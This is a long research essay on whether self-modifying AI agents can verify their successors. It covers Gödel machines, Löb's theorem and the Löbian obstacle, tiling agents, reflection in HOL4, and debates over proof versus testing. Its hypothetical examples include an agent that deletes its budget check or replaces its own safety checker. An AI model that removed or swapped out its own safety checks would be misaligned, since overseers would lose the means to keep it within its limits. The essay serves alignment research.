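Suppose the bank accepts a payment every 50 cycles but, to guard against fraud, freezes any account that keeps up this rate for long. The payment agent's axioms implied that such payments would keep going through. Every step of its proof was valid, so it switched, and soon it could not pay any bills. Because it had deleted its proof searcher, it could not find a proof that it should change back.

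The optimality theorem doesn't protect against this, because it assumes only that the axioms are consistent, and consistent axioms can still be false. The axioms are part of the trusted base, and a Gödel machine's axioms have to describe the bank as well as the computer. Schmidhuber notes that all physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic machine would have to work with theorems that hold only with some probability.

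The designers could try to avoid false axioms by assuming less about the environment. Schmidhuber lets the distribution μ be unknown and requires only that it belong to some set M, which might contain every computable distribution or a much narrower class. He is right that such assumptions can be stated formally, but it is hard to find ones that are true and still strong enough to prove anything useful. If M includes both banks that freeze busy accounts and banks that don't, switching is better with some banks and worse with others, so no proof can show that it is better with all of them. To get a single expected utility, the designers would have to give each kind of bank a probability, and the proof would then depend on those probabilities.

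Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that averages over a whole class of possible environments, shows how the broadest assumptions can make an agent impractical. Schmidhuber calls it computationally intractable, especially when the class includes everything computable. Schmidhuber's own example of a short proof involves a world where the best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly.

Zhang, a PhD student at Toronto, objects that assuming a searcher that can compute this expected utility "almost feels like cheating", because building one must be as hard as building general intelligence. This slightly overstates the difficulty, since the searcher only has to compare two utilities. But even a comparison requires a good model of the world, which the design's users have to supply.

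### Attempts to build one

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011), in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, found that they had to revise the design before they could program it. The original didn't make clear how the machine should store its model of the environment, its rewards and its lifetime. The target theorem also mentioned the switchbit without mentioning the switchprog. They solved both problems with continuations, data structures that represent what a program is going to do next. Their version of the theorem compares two continuations that start from the same state:

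```
u(s, {wait until t; switchprog})  >  u(s, {scheduler})
```

The scheduler divides time between the solver and the searcher, so the right side of the inequality again means carrying on as before. The machine could derive the inequality from its axioms, or it could generate a candidate and run both continuations on a copy of its own state until it had an answer or ran out of time.

By then they had built a virtual machine, a simulated computer, for a new language in which programs can inspect and change themselves. Steunebrink described its successor, Sleight, in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013). Code running on Sleight could read and alter its own variables and its record of unfinished calls, and had about 50 million opportunities a second to do so on an ordinary desktop. A process could cripple itself but not crash the virtual machine.

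Steunebrink considered the problem of self-inspection solved, but the proving was still to come. He was still encoding Sleight's rules of operation in a program that Sleight itself would run. He thought Löb's theorem, the source of the Löbian obstacle, might cause trouble. He also didn't know how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that contained the prover itself. Neither the 2011 paper nor the interview reports a machine that proved a rewrite useful and then adopted it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, still lists the project among early attempts to put the theory into practice.

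Steunebrink and Schmidhuber claimed that adding a proof searcher to an existing program is always harmless. Their reason was that before the first rewrite it only uses a fixed share of computing time, such as half, which a computer twice as fast would make up for. They also warned that a badly chosen utility function would drive the machine toward a poor program. The frozen bank account shows that false axioms can have the same effect, so the claim can be relied on only until the first rewrite.

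### Recent systems that use tests instead

Several recent systems are named after Gödel but do not use proofs. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a large language model reads the agent's code in memory, writes changes to it and installs them while the program runs. The agent measures its performance by a score on sample problems. In the published algorithm, new code takes effect as soon as the model submits it, and testing is a separate, optional action. A validation gate would be stricter, since the agent would adopt a rewrite only if it passed a set of tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on test scores.

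An agent can use tests to find improvements that nobody knows how to prove. On a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, a restricted version of Gödel Agent using GPT-3.5 got 64.2% right, compared with 28.0% for prompting a model to reason step by step and 53.4% for the best earlier method for designing agents automatically. But Schmidhuber's optimality theorem does not apply to the system, because a better score on these problems does not prove anything about other problems or the agent's next rewrite. According to Ren and colleagues, today's self-improving agents generally update themselves using signals such as rewards, critiques and test results.

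### Proving that a rewrite is useful and proving that it is safe

The target theorem compares the rewards the machine can expect in two possible futures, so it is about usefulness. The proof that the payment step preserves spent ≤ budget is about safety, because it rules out a bad outcome, overspending, whichever bills arrive.

Neither a proof that a rewrite is useful nor a proof that it is safe implies the other. Suppose the payment agent has nearly used up its budget, and its axioms assign a reward for every bill it pays but include no budget limit. Removing the budget test would let it pay more bills, so it could prove that this rewrite is useful even though it leads to overspending. The step that refuses every bill is provably safe but earns no reward.

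The owner could add a penalty for overspending to the utility function, but the agent would weigh it against other rewards. If the penalty is 1,000, each paid bill is worth 1, and a rewrite pays one extra bill at a 1 in 10,000 risk of overspending, the expected gain is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the agent should adopt the rewrite. The rewrite couldn't be proved safe, because the invariant has to hold every time. Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, that lets the machine adopt any rewrite that provably doesn't lower its expected utility. This version still compares expected rewards, so it allows the same trade-offs.

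Proving safety usually takes much less. The proof needs no probabilities for different kinds of bank and no comparison with rewrites the agent might find later. A proof that the faster payment program never overspends would have stayed valid when the bank froze the account. As with proof-carrying code, the agent could choose its rewrites by any means, such as tests or a language model's judgment, and prove only that each one stays within budget. It would sometimes adopt a useless rewrite, but never one that overspends, provided the trusted base is correct.

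All of this assumes that the agent can't alter its checker. If it can replace the checker, it first has to prove that the new one will accept only safe programs. When both checkers use the same logic, the agent has to prove that its own logic can be trusted.

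## Why can an agent not simply prove that its successor reasons soundly?

An agent can't go through the future reasoning of a smarter successor the way a proof about a fixed payment step can go through the code line by line. If the agent could work out what the successor would do in every situation, the successor would not be smarter. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, conclude that an agent must reason about such a successor abstractly, without computing its actions beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had named this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. Soares and Fallenstein call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection.

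Suppose the payment agent wants to hand its work to a successor that also negotiates with suppliers and will strike deals the agent could never have thought of. The agent can't list those deals, but it can read the successor's code and see that the successor acts only after proving, in the same logic the agent uses, that the action keeps within budget. If that logic is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true, the successor will stay within budget. But an agent that reasons only in this logic can't prove that the logic is sound, so it can't use this argument to prove that the successor will stay within budget.

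### What a system can prove about its own proofs

Let T be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ". Proofs are finite strings of symbols, which numbers can encode, so T can express statements about its own proofs. Write □φ for the arithmetical sentence stating that T proves φ, and ⊥ for a fixed falsehood such as 0 = 1. Then ¬□⊥ states that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T does not prove ¬□⊥.

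The reflection principle for T is the collection of all sentences □φ → φ, "if T proves φ, then φ". Anyone who relies on T presumably believes every one of them. Löb's theorem, from 1955, says how many of them T can prove:

```
If  T ⊢ □φ → φ,  then  T ⊢ φ.
```

T can prove that its proofs of φ are reliable only if it can prove φ. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where φ is ⊥, a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that T is consistent, so if T proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1.

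The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Gödel's method of self-reference supplies a sentence L that is equivalent, provably in T, to □L → φ. In other words, L amounts to "if T proves me, then φ". The argument also uses three standard facts about □. If T proves a sentence, T can prove that it does. T can prove that its theorems are closed under drawing consequences. And T can prove the first of these facts about itself, which gives □L → □□L. Each line below is a theorem of T, provided that T proves line 5:

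```
1.  □L → □(□L → φ)        from the definition of L
2.  □L → (□□L → □φ)       from 1
3.  □L → □□L              T can verify its own proofs
4.  □L → □φ               from 2 and 3
5.  □φ → φ                the assumption
6.  □L → φ                from 4 and 5
7.  L                     because L is equivalent to 6
8.  □L                    because T has just proved L
9.  φ                     from 6 and 8
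```

The argument holds whatever φ is about. *Löb's Theorem* formalises several versions of it in the proof assistant Agda and concludes that if the theorem holds for a language whose programs all terminate, nobody can write an interpreter for that language in the language itself.

The steps don't depend on arithmetic either. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies them to the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. These logics usually assume that whatever an agent knows is true, or at least that an agent never believes a contradiction. Once the agent can form sentences like L, either assumption makes the logic inconsistent. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the inconsistency.

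### From the agent's rule to the obstacle

Let the payment agent, A, follow a simple rule. It takes an action a only if T ⊢ a → G, where a is short for "the agent takes action a", and the goal G is that total payments never exceed the budget. The proposed successor, B, follows the same rule with the same T. Building B is itself an action, so A needs a proof that building B leads to G. The natural argument has four steps:

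1. If A builds B, then B takes some action b.
2. B acts only on proofs, so T proves b → G. In symbols, □(b → G).
3. Therefore b → G.
4. B takes action b, so G.

A can establish the first two steps by reading B's code, and the last follows by elementary logic. Step 3 is an instance of the reflection principle. Since A doesn't know which action B will take, it needs one such instance for every action B could take. By Löb's theorem, T proves all these instances only if it proves b → G for every b, including the b that pays one supplier twice the budget. B could then find that proof, make the payment and overspend.

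This is the Löbian obstacle. It is harmless when B's options are so limited that T can prove b → G for each of them separately, but then A has examined every possible action in advance, and B's rule about proofs adds nothing.

In the argument above, A can't use the fact that B has a proof unless A sees the proof, even though B may be safe and uses the same logic A relies on for everything else. This difficulty differs from the one that makes a Gödel machine miss useful rewrites whose benefit it can't prove. *Here’s a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification* describes demanding a safety proof with every modification as the "obvious" strategy from which MIRI's work started, and adds that the objection to it isn't that some safe modifications lack such proofs.

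*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose an agent builds an assistant that does nothing but prove theorems in T and report when it has proved a sentence that would license some action. The agent learns from the report that T proves the sentence, but it can't infer that the sentence is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows that the check will succeed. The same problem can arise with the agent's own proofs, since it may have a short proof that a proof of some sentence exists when the proof itself is too long to write out.

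An agent can work around this problem with an assistant by asking for the assistant's proof and checking it, as in proof-carrying code. This doesn't work with a successor that replaces the agent, because the agent will no longer be there to check the proofs its successor produces.

### Why weaker successors only postpone the problem

Löb's theorem restricts what a system can prove about itself. It doesn't stop a strong system from proving the reflection principle for a weaker one, in which case logicians and MIRI's researchers speak of the first system trusting the second. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the reflection principle for T₀, let T₂ be T₁ plus the reflection principle for T₁, and so on. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, call the resulting scheme descending trust:

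```
T₁₀₀ ⊢ □₉₉ φ → φ
T₉₉  ⊢ □₉₈ φ → φ
  …
```

Here □₉₉ φ means that T₉₉ proves φ. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can complete all four steps for a successor that reasons in T₉₉. That successor can approve one that reasons in T₉₈. A hundred generations after the first agent, the current agent reasons in T₀ and can't approve any successor of this kind.

Each generation also proves less than its parent. T₁₀₀ proves that T₉₉ is consistent, which T₉₉ itself can't prove. A successor might still be faster and better at finding proofs, but it can never prove some theorems that its parent could. Starting at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ allows more generations but doesn't change the pattern. Extending the sequence past the finite numbers to the infinite ordinals doesn't change it either, because every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

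Harrison's proof that HOL is consistent, which needed an extra axiom, is one step in such a hierarchy. A person who wants to verify one prover once can take that step, but an agent that expects to rewrite itself indefinitely would run out of steps.

### Chains of agents that keep their strength

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for tiling agents, which can keep approving successors much like themselves. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the paper, explains that they worked with proofs because proofs from true axioms don't add an independent risk of catastrophe at each rewrite. Such risks would accumulate, and even a risk of 1 in 1,000 per rewrite would make a catastrophe more likely than not after 700 rewrites.

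According to Weaver, the paper gives two ways to construct an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify starting the next and none falls below a set level of proving power. He calls both constructions clever but nonstandard in flavour.

One construction, nicknamed Marcello's waterfall after Herreshoff, uses a sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Each Tₙ contains the principle that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, provided that no number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. For any particular n, Tₙ can prove that this condition holds by checking finitely many numbers, so it can prove the principle without the condition. But none of the theories can prove that the condition holds for every n, since that would amount to proving set theory consistent. If set theory is in fact consistent, this limitation is enough to keep all the theories consistent.

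Although these theories are consistent, they prove falsehoods. Suppose a new agent takes over each day, and the goal is for one of them to eventually pay a bill that has no deadline. Agent n can pay the bill or leave it to agent n + 1. Agent n + 1 will act only on a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that its action leads to payment. Since Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, Tₙ proves that leaving the bill to agent n + 1 leads to payment. Every agent can find such a proof and leave the bill to the next. If they all do, nobody ever pays, and every theory in the chain has proved something false. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

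The other construction, parametric polymorphism, uses one theory for all the agents. The theory contains a symbol κ for a natural number that it doesn't specify, and a limited reflection principle:

```
If κ > 0 and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).
```

When κ is 0, the principle is trivially true, so everything the theory proves is true when κ is 0. The principle is therefore true when κ is 1, so everything the theory proves is true when κ is 1, and so on for every number.

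Suppose the payment agent acts only if the theory proves that doing so will lead to no overspending in the next κ steps. Its successor, which takes over one step later, acts only on a proof that there will be no overspending in the κ steps from then on. By the limited reflection principle, the agent can infer that there will be no overspending in κ − 1 of those steps. It can check the present step directly, which gives the κ steps its own rule requires. If κ is 0, there are no steps to check. The successor has the same theory and rule, so it can approve its own successor in the same way.

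According to a comment on *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, an agent of this kind never discovers anything about κ, so even a late agent in the line would not find that κ is too small. The comment says that the agent can always build another agent like itself, and can prove that it can.

The construction also avoids procrastination. The statement "somebody pays the bill within κ steps" is false when κ is 0, so an agent can't prove it by leaving the bill to a successor. The drawback is that the agent must express its goal in terms of κ. It proves that there will be no overspending for κ steps, but this argument doesn't let it prove that there will never be any. People reasoning outside the theory can draw that conclusion because they can see that its theorems hold for every κ.

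Both constructions are purely logical. The announcement describes the paper as very far from how a realistic AI would work, and compares it to working out how to play perfect chess given infinite computing power. The agents described so far also accept any action that provably reaches the goal. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) instead considers agents that look for improvements on a fallback plan, and shows that they can approve similar successors in environments described by a causal graph with a particular structure.

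### Acting on what one may assert

Weaver proposes changing what an agent may act on while keeping T's theorems about itself the same. The simplest change would let an agent act on a proof of □φ wherever it may act on a proof of φ. This solves the problem of the assistant's report. Milawa does something similar when it accepts a proof written in larger steps on the grounds that a primitive proof exists.

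Weaver shows that this isn't enough. Suppose the agent may act once it knows that every bill fits the budget, and it has proved that, for every n, T proves that bill n fits. It still can't conclude that every bill fits. No consistent system can make this inference in general. For each number g, T can prove that T proves "g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". Either g doesn't encode one, and a finite check confirms this, or it does, and then T is inconsistent and proves everything. A system that could always infer "every case is true" from "T proves every case" would therefore prove its own consistency.

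Weaver adds a new predicate to the system. Assert(φ) means that φ is assertible, that is, that a perfect rational justification for φ exists. Two of its properties matter most:

- The system includes φ → Assert(φ), because whoever has a justification for φ can recognise it as one.
- The system leaves out Assert(φ) → φ, because this would endorse all justifications at once, including any that relied on this very principle.

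The logic also drops the usual assumption that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. With these restrictions, a sentence that amounts to "I am not assertible" causes no contradiction. One can prove that the sentence is false, but the next step of the usual paradox requires the omitted principle.

The enlarged system can prove that each of its theorems is assertible, and that its consistency is assertible. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because "assertible" doesn't imply "true" within the system. Weaver then adds the box rule, which says that if an agent may act on φ, it may also act on Assert(φ). An agent that learns that its assistant has proved φ can therefore infer Assert(φ) and act. The rule also covers the case of the bills, because the axioms allow a step from "each case is assertible" to "it is assertible that every case holds".

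The safety of the box rule depends on the soundness of the agent's original axioms. The agent can't prove that soundness, so it stays in the trusted base. Weaver shows that if the original system is sound, the enlarged one never proves a false arithmetical sentence and never proves that one is assertible. Consistency isn't enough. Ordinary arithmetic plus the axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" is a consistent system, but its enlargement proves Assert(0 = 1), and an agent that used it could act on any statement.

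All this lets an agent use another agent's conclusion after receiving it. Approving a successor is harder, because the agent has to endorse every judgement the successor might ever make. Weaver first suggests forbidding the second agent from acting, so that it can only prove theorems for the first. For an agent that modifies itself, he notes, this could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite. The payment agent, for example, could rewrite the part that searches for good deals but not the part that decides and pays.

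For a successor that acts on its own, Weaver builds a chain that resembles parametric polymorphism. It uses constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each larger by 1 than the next. The goal has to be assertible κ₁ times over for the first agent, A, and κ₂ times over for its successor, B. Writing Assert^κ for κ repetitions of Assert, A argues as follows:

```
B takes action b only on a proof:        □( b → Assert^κ₂(G) )
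every theorem is assertible:             Assert( b → Assert^κ₂(G) )
B takes action b, so this is assertible: Assert( b )
from the last two lines:                 Assert( Assert^κ₂(G) )
because κ₁ = κ₂ + 1:                     Assert^κ₁(G)
```

The last line is what A's rule requires. No sequence of ordinary whole numbers can decrease by 1 forever without becoming negative, but any finite part of the sequence exists, so the axioms never lead to a contradiction. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as "some unspecified very large number". The agents conclude that the goal is assertible that many times over, but they have no rule for deriving the goal itself from that. He doubts that the problem of delegated action has any standard solution without a fundamental change to the problem.

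### A reflection principle in a theorem prover

Most of this work has not been implemented. The main exception is Fallenstein and Kumar's *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), which implements a principle of the form "if HOL proves φ, then φ" in the theorem prover HOL4.

The implementation constructs a model of HOL inside HOL, a universe of sets in which every type and constant has a counterpart. HOL's rules preserve truth in such models, so any provable φ is true in this one. But truth in the model is a fact about sets, while φ might be about numbers or programs. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore make the counterparts match the originals and prove that φ means the same inside the model as outside. Their software produces this proof for each φ a user supplies, and HOL4's kernel checks it, so users don't have to trust the software.

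By Löb's theorem, HOL can't prove such a principle for arbitrary φ unless HOL is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Kumar's version depends on the assumption that a large cardinal exists, which here means a size large enough for a set of that size to hold a whole model of HOL. HOL can't prove that such a cardinal exists. The principle covers only proofs that don't use this assumption. Covering proofs that assume one large cardinal requires assuming a larger one, which leads back to descending trust.

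Their extension, model polymorphism, assumes an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and leaves open which level an agent is on. In Kumar and Fallenstein's later summary, the level is again an unspecified κ, and the principle reads:

```
T(κ+1)  ⊢  for all n:  □κ φ(n) → φ(n)
```

Here □κ φ(n) means that the system at level κ proves φ(n). The "for all n" lets an agent apply the principle to all of a successor's possible actions at once, without naming any of them. Fallenstein and Kumar designed the technique for verifying systems that can replace themselves, including the mechanism they use to judge replacements. The payment agent would be such a system if it accepted any new version of itself that came with a safety proof, and if that version then judged later ones in its own way.

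Kumar and Fallenstein then tried it in Botworld, a simulated grid world in which robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. Their task was to build a robot that can turn itself into a provably safe robot of the same general design. "Safe" could mean, for example, that a particular robot survives. In this design, a sophisticated but untrusted program called the suggester proposes a command, along with a proof that the command is no worse than a default. A simple program called the verifier checks the proof and issues either the suggested command or the default.

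By 2017 they had a formal description of Botworld, the design and part of a correctness proof. The library for model polymorphism was still unfinished. Two difficulties held them up:

- They had to paste the suggester's text into the robot's program beforehand, because a verified way of running code produced at run time was still a research problem. A robot that writes its own successor needs exactly that.
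- The suggester's proofs had to include definitions of Botworld, the utility function and the polymorphism machinery, all inside the internal copy of the logic. The time taken by the 2015 library grew faster than the number of definitions.

Their presentation put the remaining work on a self-improving Botworld agent at 4 person-years, on top of more than 25 already spent on the underlying tools. That is a lot of work for one agent in a toy world, but most of it went into general tools such as CakeML, which have other uses. The estimate suggests that the engineering was feasible. The presentation also lists descending trust and model polymorphism as partial solutions.

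### Probabilities instead of proofs

Real agents seldom have proofs about the world, so it matters whether an agent that reasons with probabilities meets the same obstacle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein, however, reported that many of the Gödelian obstacles carry over straightforwardly to early probabilistic logics.

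Self-reference causes trouble for probabilities even without Löb's theorem. An agent that knows its own probabilities exactly cannot consistently assign one to a sentence equivalent to "the agent gives this sentence a probability below ½". If it assigns a probability below ½, the sentence is true and the agent knows it, so the probability should be 1. If it assigns ½ or more, the sentence is false and the agent knows that too, so the probability should be 0. In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed that a coherent assignment of probabilities exists if the agent knows its own probabilities only approximately, though to any desired precision. Demski and colleagues point out that computing this assignment is infeasible.

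Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is computable in principle. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them day by day as it does more computation. Its self-trust property is roughly this, where Pₙ is its probability on day n and m is a later day:

```
Pₙ( φ  |  Pₘ(φ) > p )  is at least about  p
```

If the inductor supposes that it will later give φ a probability above, say, 90%, then its probability for φ given that supposition is at least about 90%. The exact theorem uses a slightly blurred threshold to handle sentences like the one about ½. The inductor doesn't need to know what its later self will have worked out, so the result is consistent with the Vingean principle.

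A logical inductor's trust in its own later beliefs provides neither certainty nor a guarantee about any particular day. The property holds only approximately, with an error that shrinks to zero as the day n grows, and it gives no date by which the error is small. Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The property also concerns only beliefs, and an agent choosing a successor needs a decision theory as well.

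Demski and colleagues try to supply one for agents that maximise expected utility. They use updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. In the version where the agent picks a complete policy at the outset, their theorem follows almost immediately. For any policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it. If utility depends only on behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues call this result unsatisfying because the agent makes a single decision and never has to trust a later one.

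The more interesting theorem is about an agent that chooses one action at a time, knowing that its later self will follow the same decision rule but not what it will do. Again the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, but the assumptions are strong. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one situation and cannot trigger another modification. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice at least as highly as it would if it knew what that choice would be. The paper compares this with knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and acknowledges that this assumption comes close to violating the Vingean principle.

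The paper presents these results as sketches. Even in finished form, the theorems would show only that an agent of this kind has no motive to change itself. They would not tell an agent that wants to become smarter when it may safely approve a change, which is the question Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to answer.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an agent that trusts its successor only approximately and for a limited period, without an exact proof that the successor is sound. This avoids the Löbian obstacle, which arises from requiring such a proof. But it also reintroduces the independent risk at each rewrite that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to avoid. Whether that is acceptable depends on how large the risk is and how many rewrites follow.

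### What an agent can still prove about its successor

The obstacle applies only to proving that everything a successor concludes by reasoning in the agent's own logic is true. It doesn't stop an agent from proving a fixed, concrete property of a particular successor.

If the negotiating successor's code sends every payment through the old test, amount ≤ budget − spent, and nothing else in the program can send money or change the three numbers, the agent can prove that this successor preserves spent ≤ budget. As with the retrained network that only proposed bills, the proof doesn't depend on how the successor chose its deals. The negotiating part could reason in an inconsistent logic and the invariant would still hold. The proof is also compatible with the Vingean principle, because it covers all possible payments without the agent having to predict any of them.

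The obstacle returns if the successor drops the test and instead pays a bill whenever it has proved in T that the bill fits the budget. To show that this successor stays within budget, the agent has to infer "the bill fits" from "T proves that the bill fits". The property to be proved is the same as before, but the successor's safety now depends on whether its conclusions are true.

An agent can also prove a good deal about a successor's proofs without proving that their conclusions are true. Milawa, for example, requires a proof that anything a new checker can prove is also provable in the old one (□new φ → □old φ). This proof needs no reflection principle, and it lets anyone who trusted the original system trust the new checker too.

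The Löbian obstacle is also separate from the limits that follow from Rice's theorem. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that no universal procedure can certify whether a change to a program is an improvement, and relates this to Rice's theorem. The Löbian obstacle arises even with a single successor, including one that is a copy of the agent.

An agent's job determines how much of its safety can rest on fixed properties. Soares and Fallenstein contrast a military drone, for which existing verification techniques could ensure obedience to certain rules of engagement, with an artificial general running an entire war. People can write the drone's rules in advance and check each action against them. The general would have far more freedom to invent strategies, and nobody knows how to write a test of its orders as simple as comparing a bill with a budget.

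## Is proof needed, or would program analysis, testing and oversight do?

An agent avoids the Löbian obstacle if it never relies on proofs that its successors reason soundly. Whether it needs such proofs is a separate question from whether it could find them. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student who had worked on both AI and program verification, was sceptical that they were either necessary or feasible.

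In 2013 Steinhardt debated this with Benya Fallenstein (then writing as Benja) in the comments on Muehlhauser's *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*. Steinhardt thought MIRI had not considered Löb's theorem concretely enough. He wrote that people predict their own future behaviour without running into the theorem, and that program analysis, in which programs prove facts about other programs, works well even though the general problem is undecidable. Fallenstein agreed about program analysis but replied that MIRI's argument had never relied on undecidability.

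### Choosing rewrites that are easy to check

Steinhardt described an agent that repeats three steps:

```
while true:
    action      := chooseAction(world_state)
    world_state := propagateWorldState(world_state, action)
    utility     := calculateUtility(world_state)
```

The agent considers replacing chooseAction with a new rule, chooseAction2. Before it does so, it has to prove that the new rule will eventually do better and keep doing better:

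```
There is an N such that  utility2(n) > utility(n)  for all n > N.
```

No checker can decide this for every possible replacement, just as none can decide for every program whether it overspends. But Steinhardt argued that the agent writes chooseAction2 itself, so it can write one that is easy to analyse. He suggested dividing the world states into finitely many pieces and drawing an arrow from one piece to another whenever a state in the first can lead to a state in the second. The result is a finite automaton, which a program can check completely.

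Suppose the payment agent has 12 unpaid bills, and one more arrives at the end of each round. Its utility is minus the number of unpaid bills. The old rule pays one bill a round, so the backlog stays at 12. The new rule pays up to three. A full description of the world would include the sender, date and amount of every bill, which gives far too many states to check one by one. But the agent can sort them all into seven pieces by the size of the backlog: 0–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8, 9–10, 11–12, and 13 or more. Starting from 12 bills, the arrows are:

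```
old rule:  11–12 → 11–12 → …
new rule:  11–12 → 9–10 → 7–8 → 5–6 → 3–4 → 0–2 → 0–2 → …
```

From the fifth round on, the new rule leaves at most 2 bills unpaid, while the old one always leaves at least 11. The condition therefore holds with N = 4.

The diagram over-approximates the agent's behaviour. Every real run follows some path of arrows, so anything true of all the paths is true of all real runs, but some paths may match no real run. If the agent had used only three pieces (0–4, 5–11, and 12 or more), the last piece would have an arrow to itself, because a backlog of 20 leads to one of 18. The diagram would allow the backlog to stay at 12 or more forever, which never happens, and the check would fail to prove the condition. Steinhardt explained that an analysis tool can give three verdicts: the program meets its specification, it doesn't, or "unsure". An agent that gets "unsure"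 can divide the states more finely or, as he recommended, try a different rewrite.

Checking the automaton is itself a way of proving a theorem about chooseAction2. Steinhardt's example therefore shows that an agent can easily prove useful things about a rewrite it has designed for that purpose, but not that the agent could do without proof. Steinhardt also proposed a more general rule, that every modification come with a safety proof. Both proposals rule out some safe rewrites, but he didn't think this would hamper the agent much.

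Another participant doubted that such tools would be enough for a very capable agent. This person had written a checker for .NET programs that tracks which types of value can be on the program's stack after each instruction. The checker fills in the details of each proof, but the participant had worked out the form the proofs take. The participant thought that an agent limited to forms of proof supplied by people would have huge gaps in its abilities.

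Someone also asked how Steinhardt would prove anything about a neural network without running it. He answered that one can prove that its outputs always stay within a defined range, but not that it will classify the next image correctly, because it might not. He thought people probably want a safe rewrite to satisfy a contract between the old and new programs, for example that they behave similarly enough, and that verification was already relatively good at such contracts. The payment agent could use one to limit how far a retrained network's judgements depart from the old network's, though this would help only if the old judgements were good.

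### A million successors

Fallenstein's main objection was that this sort of analysis examines one program in detail, while a self-improving AI is the start of a long chain. The first agent, AI₁, builds AI₂, and so on up to AI₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, whose builder is far smarter than any person and uses design principles that people don't understand. Nobody can divide the states of AI₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ into pieces in advance. Its safety has to follow from how it came about. AI₉₉₉,₉₉₉ builds only safe successors because AI₉₉₉,₉₉₈ built it and also builds only safe successors, and so on back to the beginning. AI₁ can't foresee the later designs either, so it too needs to reason this way, which leads to the Löbian obstacle.

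Fallenstein added that Steinhardt was already relying on this kind of reasoning. Anyone who calls an agent safe because it accepts only rewrites with safety proofs is assuming that such rewrites are safe. Steinhardt trusted proofs in this way when he judged the first agent, but he called it naive for the agent to do the same with its successor.

Designers could require every rewrite to pass the same fixed checker, as with proof-carrying code, and to leave that checker in place. The agents in the chain then wouldn't have to trust their successors' reasoning, even though nobody can examine the millionth successor in advance. AI₉₉₉,₉₉₉ would supply a proof about AI₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ when building it, and no agent would have to prove that the checker's logic is sound.

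This works only for a property that people can write down at the start. Fallenstein had harder cases in mind, such as a distant descendant that has whole solar systems of computing hardware and must avoid running simulations that happen to contain suffering beings. Nobody has a specification for that as clear as spent ≤ budget. The argument from long chains therefore supports the need for general trust only where no fixed specification is adequate, or where a successor has to replace the checker with one that can prove more. The argument does not provide a way to establish that trust.

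Steinhardt replied that MIRI had given no concrete example of the obstacle causing trouble, and that every example he could think of, from his own work and his colleagues', suggested the opposite. Fallenstein could offer toy models in which an agent that reasons by logic and has an exact description of its environment fails to approve a successor it should approve. Fallenstein couldn't describe a realistic AI that runs into the obstacle, explaining that nobody could yet describe any realistic AI of the kind in question. That is a fair reason for the missing example, but it also means that the argument that the obstacle had to be overcome rested on a guess about how such an AI would work.

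### A module that vetoes rewrites

In another participant's thought experiment, an AI controls a robotic arm in a box that contains ingredients for baking cakes and a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan that has a non-negligible probability of pressing the button, as well as any plan whose outcome it can't predict. A goddess has removed every bug from the module, the software it runs on and the hardware.

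The cakes aren't very good, so the builders let the planning part edit a copy of the AI's code and replace the whole program, including the safety module, with the edited copy. The module still has to approve the replacement, like any other plan. The participant asked whether the AI would now be dangerous, or safe but unable to improve much. Would the module veto even replacing bubble sort, a slow sorting method, with merge sort, a faster one?

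One reply was that the AI would be safe but unable to improve itself effectively, because the module's designers hadn't planned for self-modification. This is probably right for a module that can predict only how tools bounce off walls. It couldn't predict what new programs would do, so it would veto them all.

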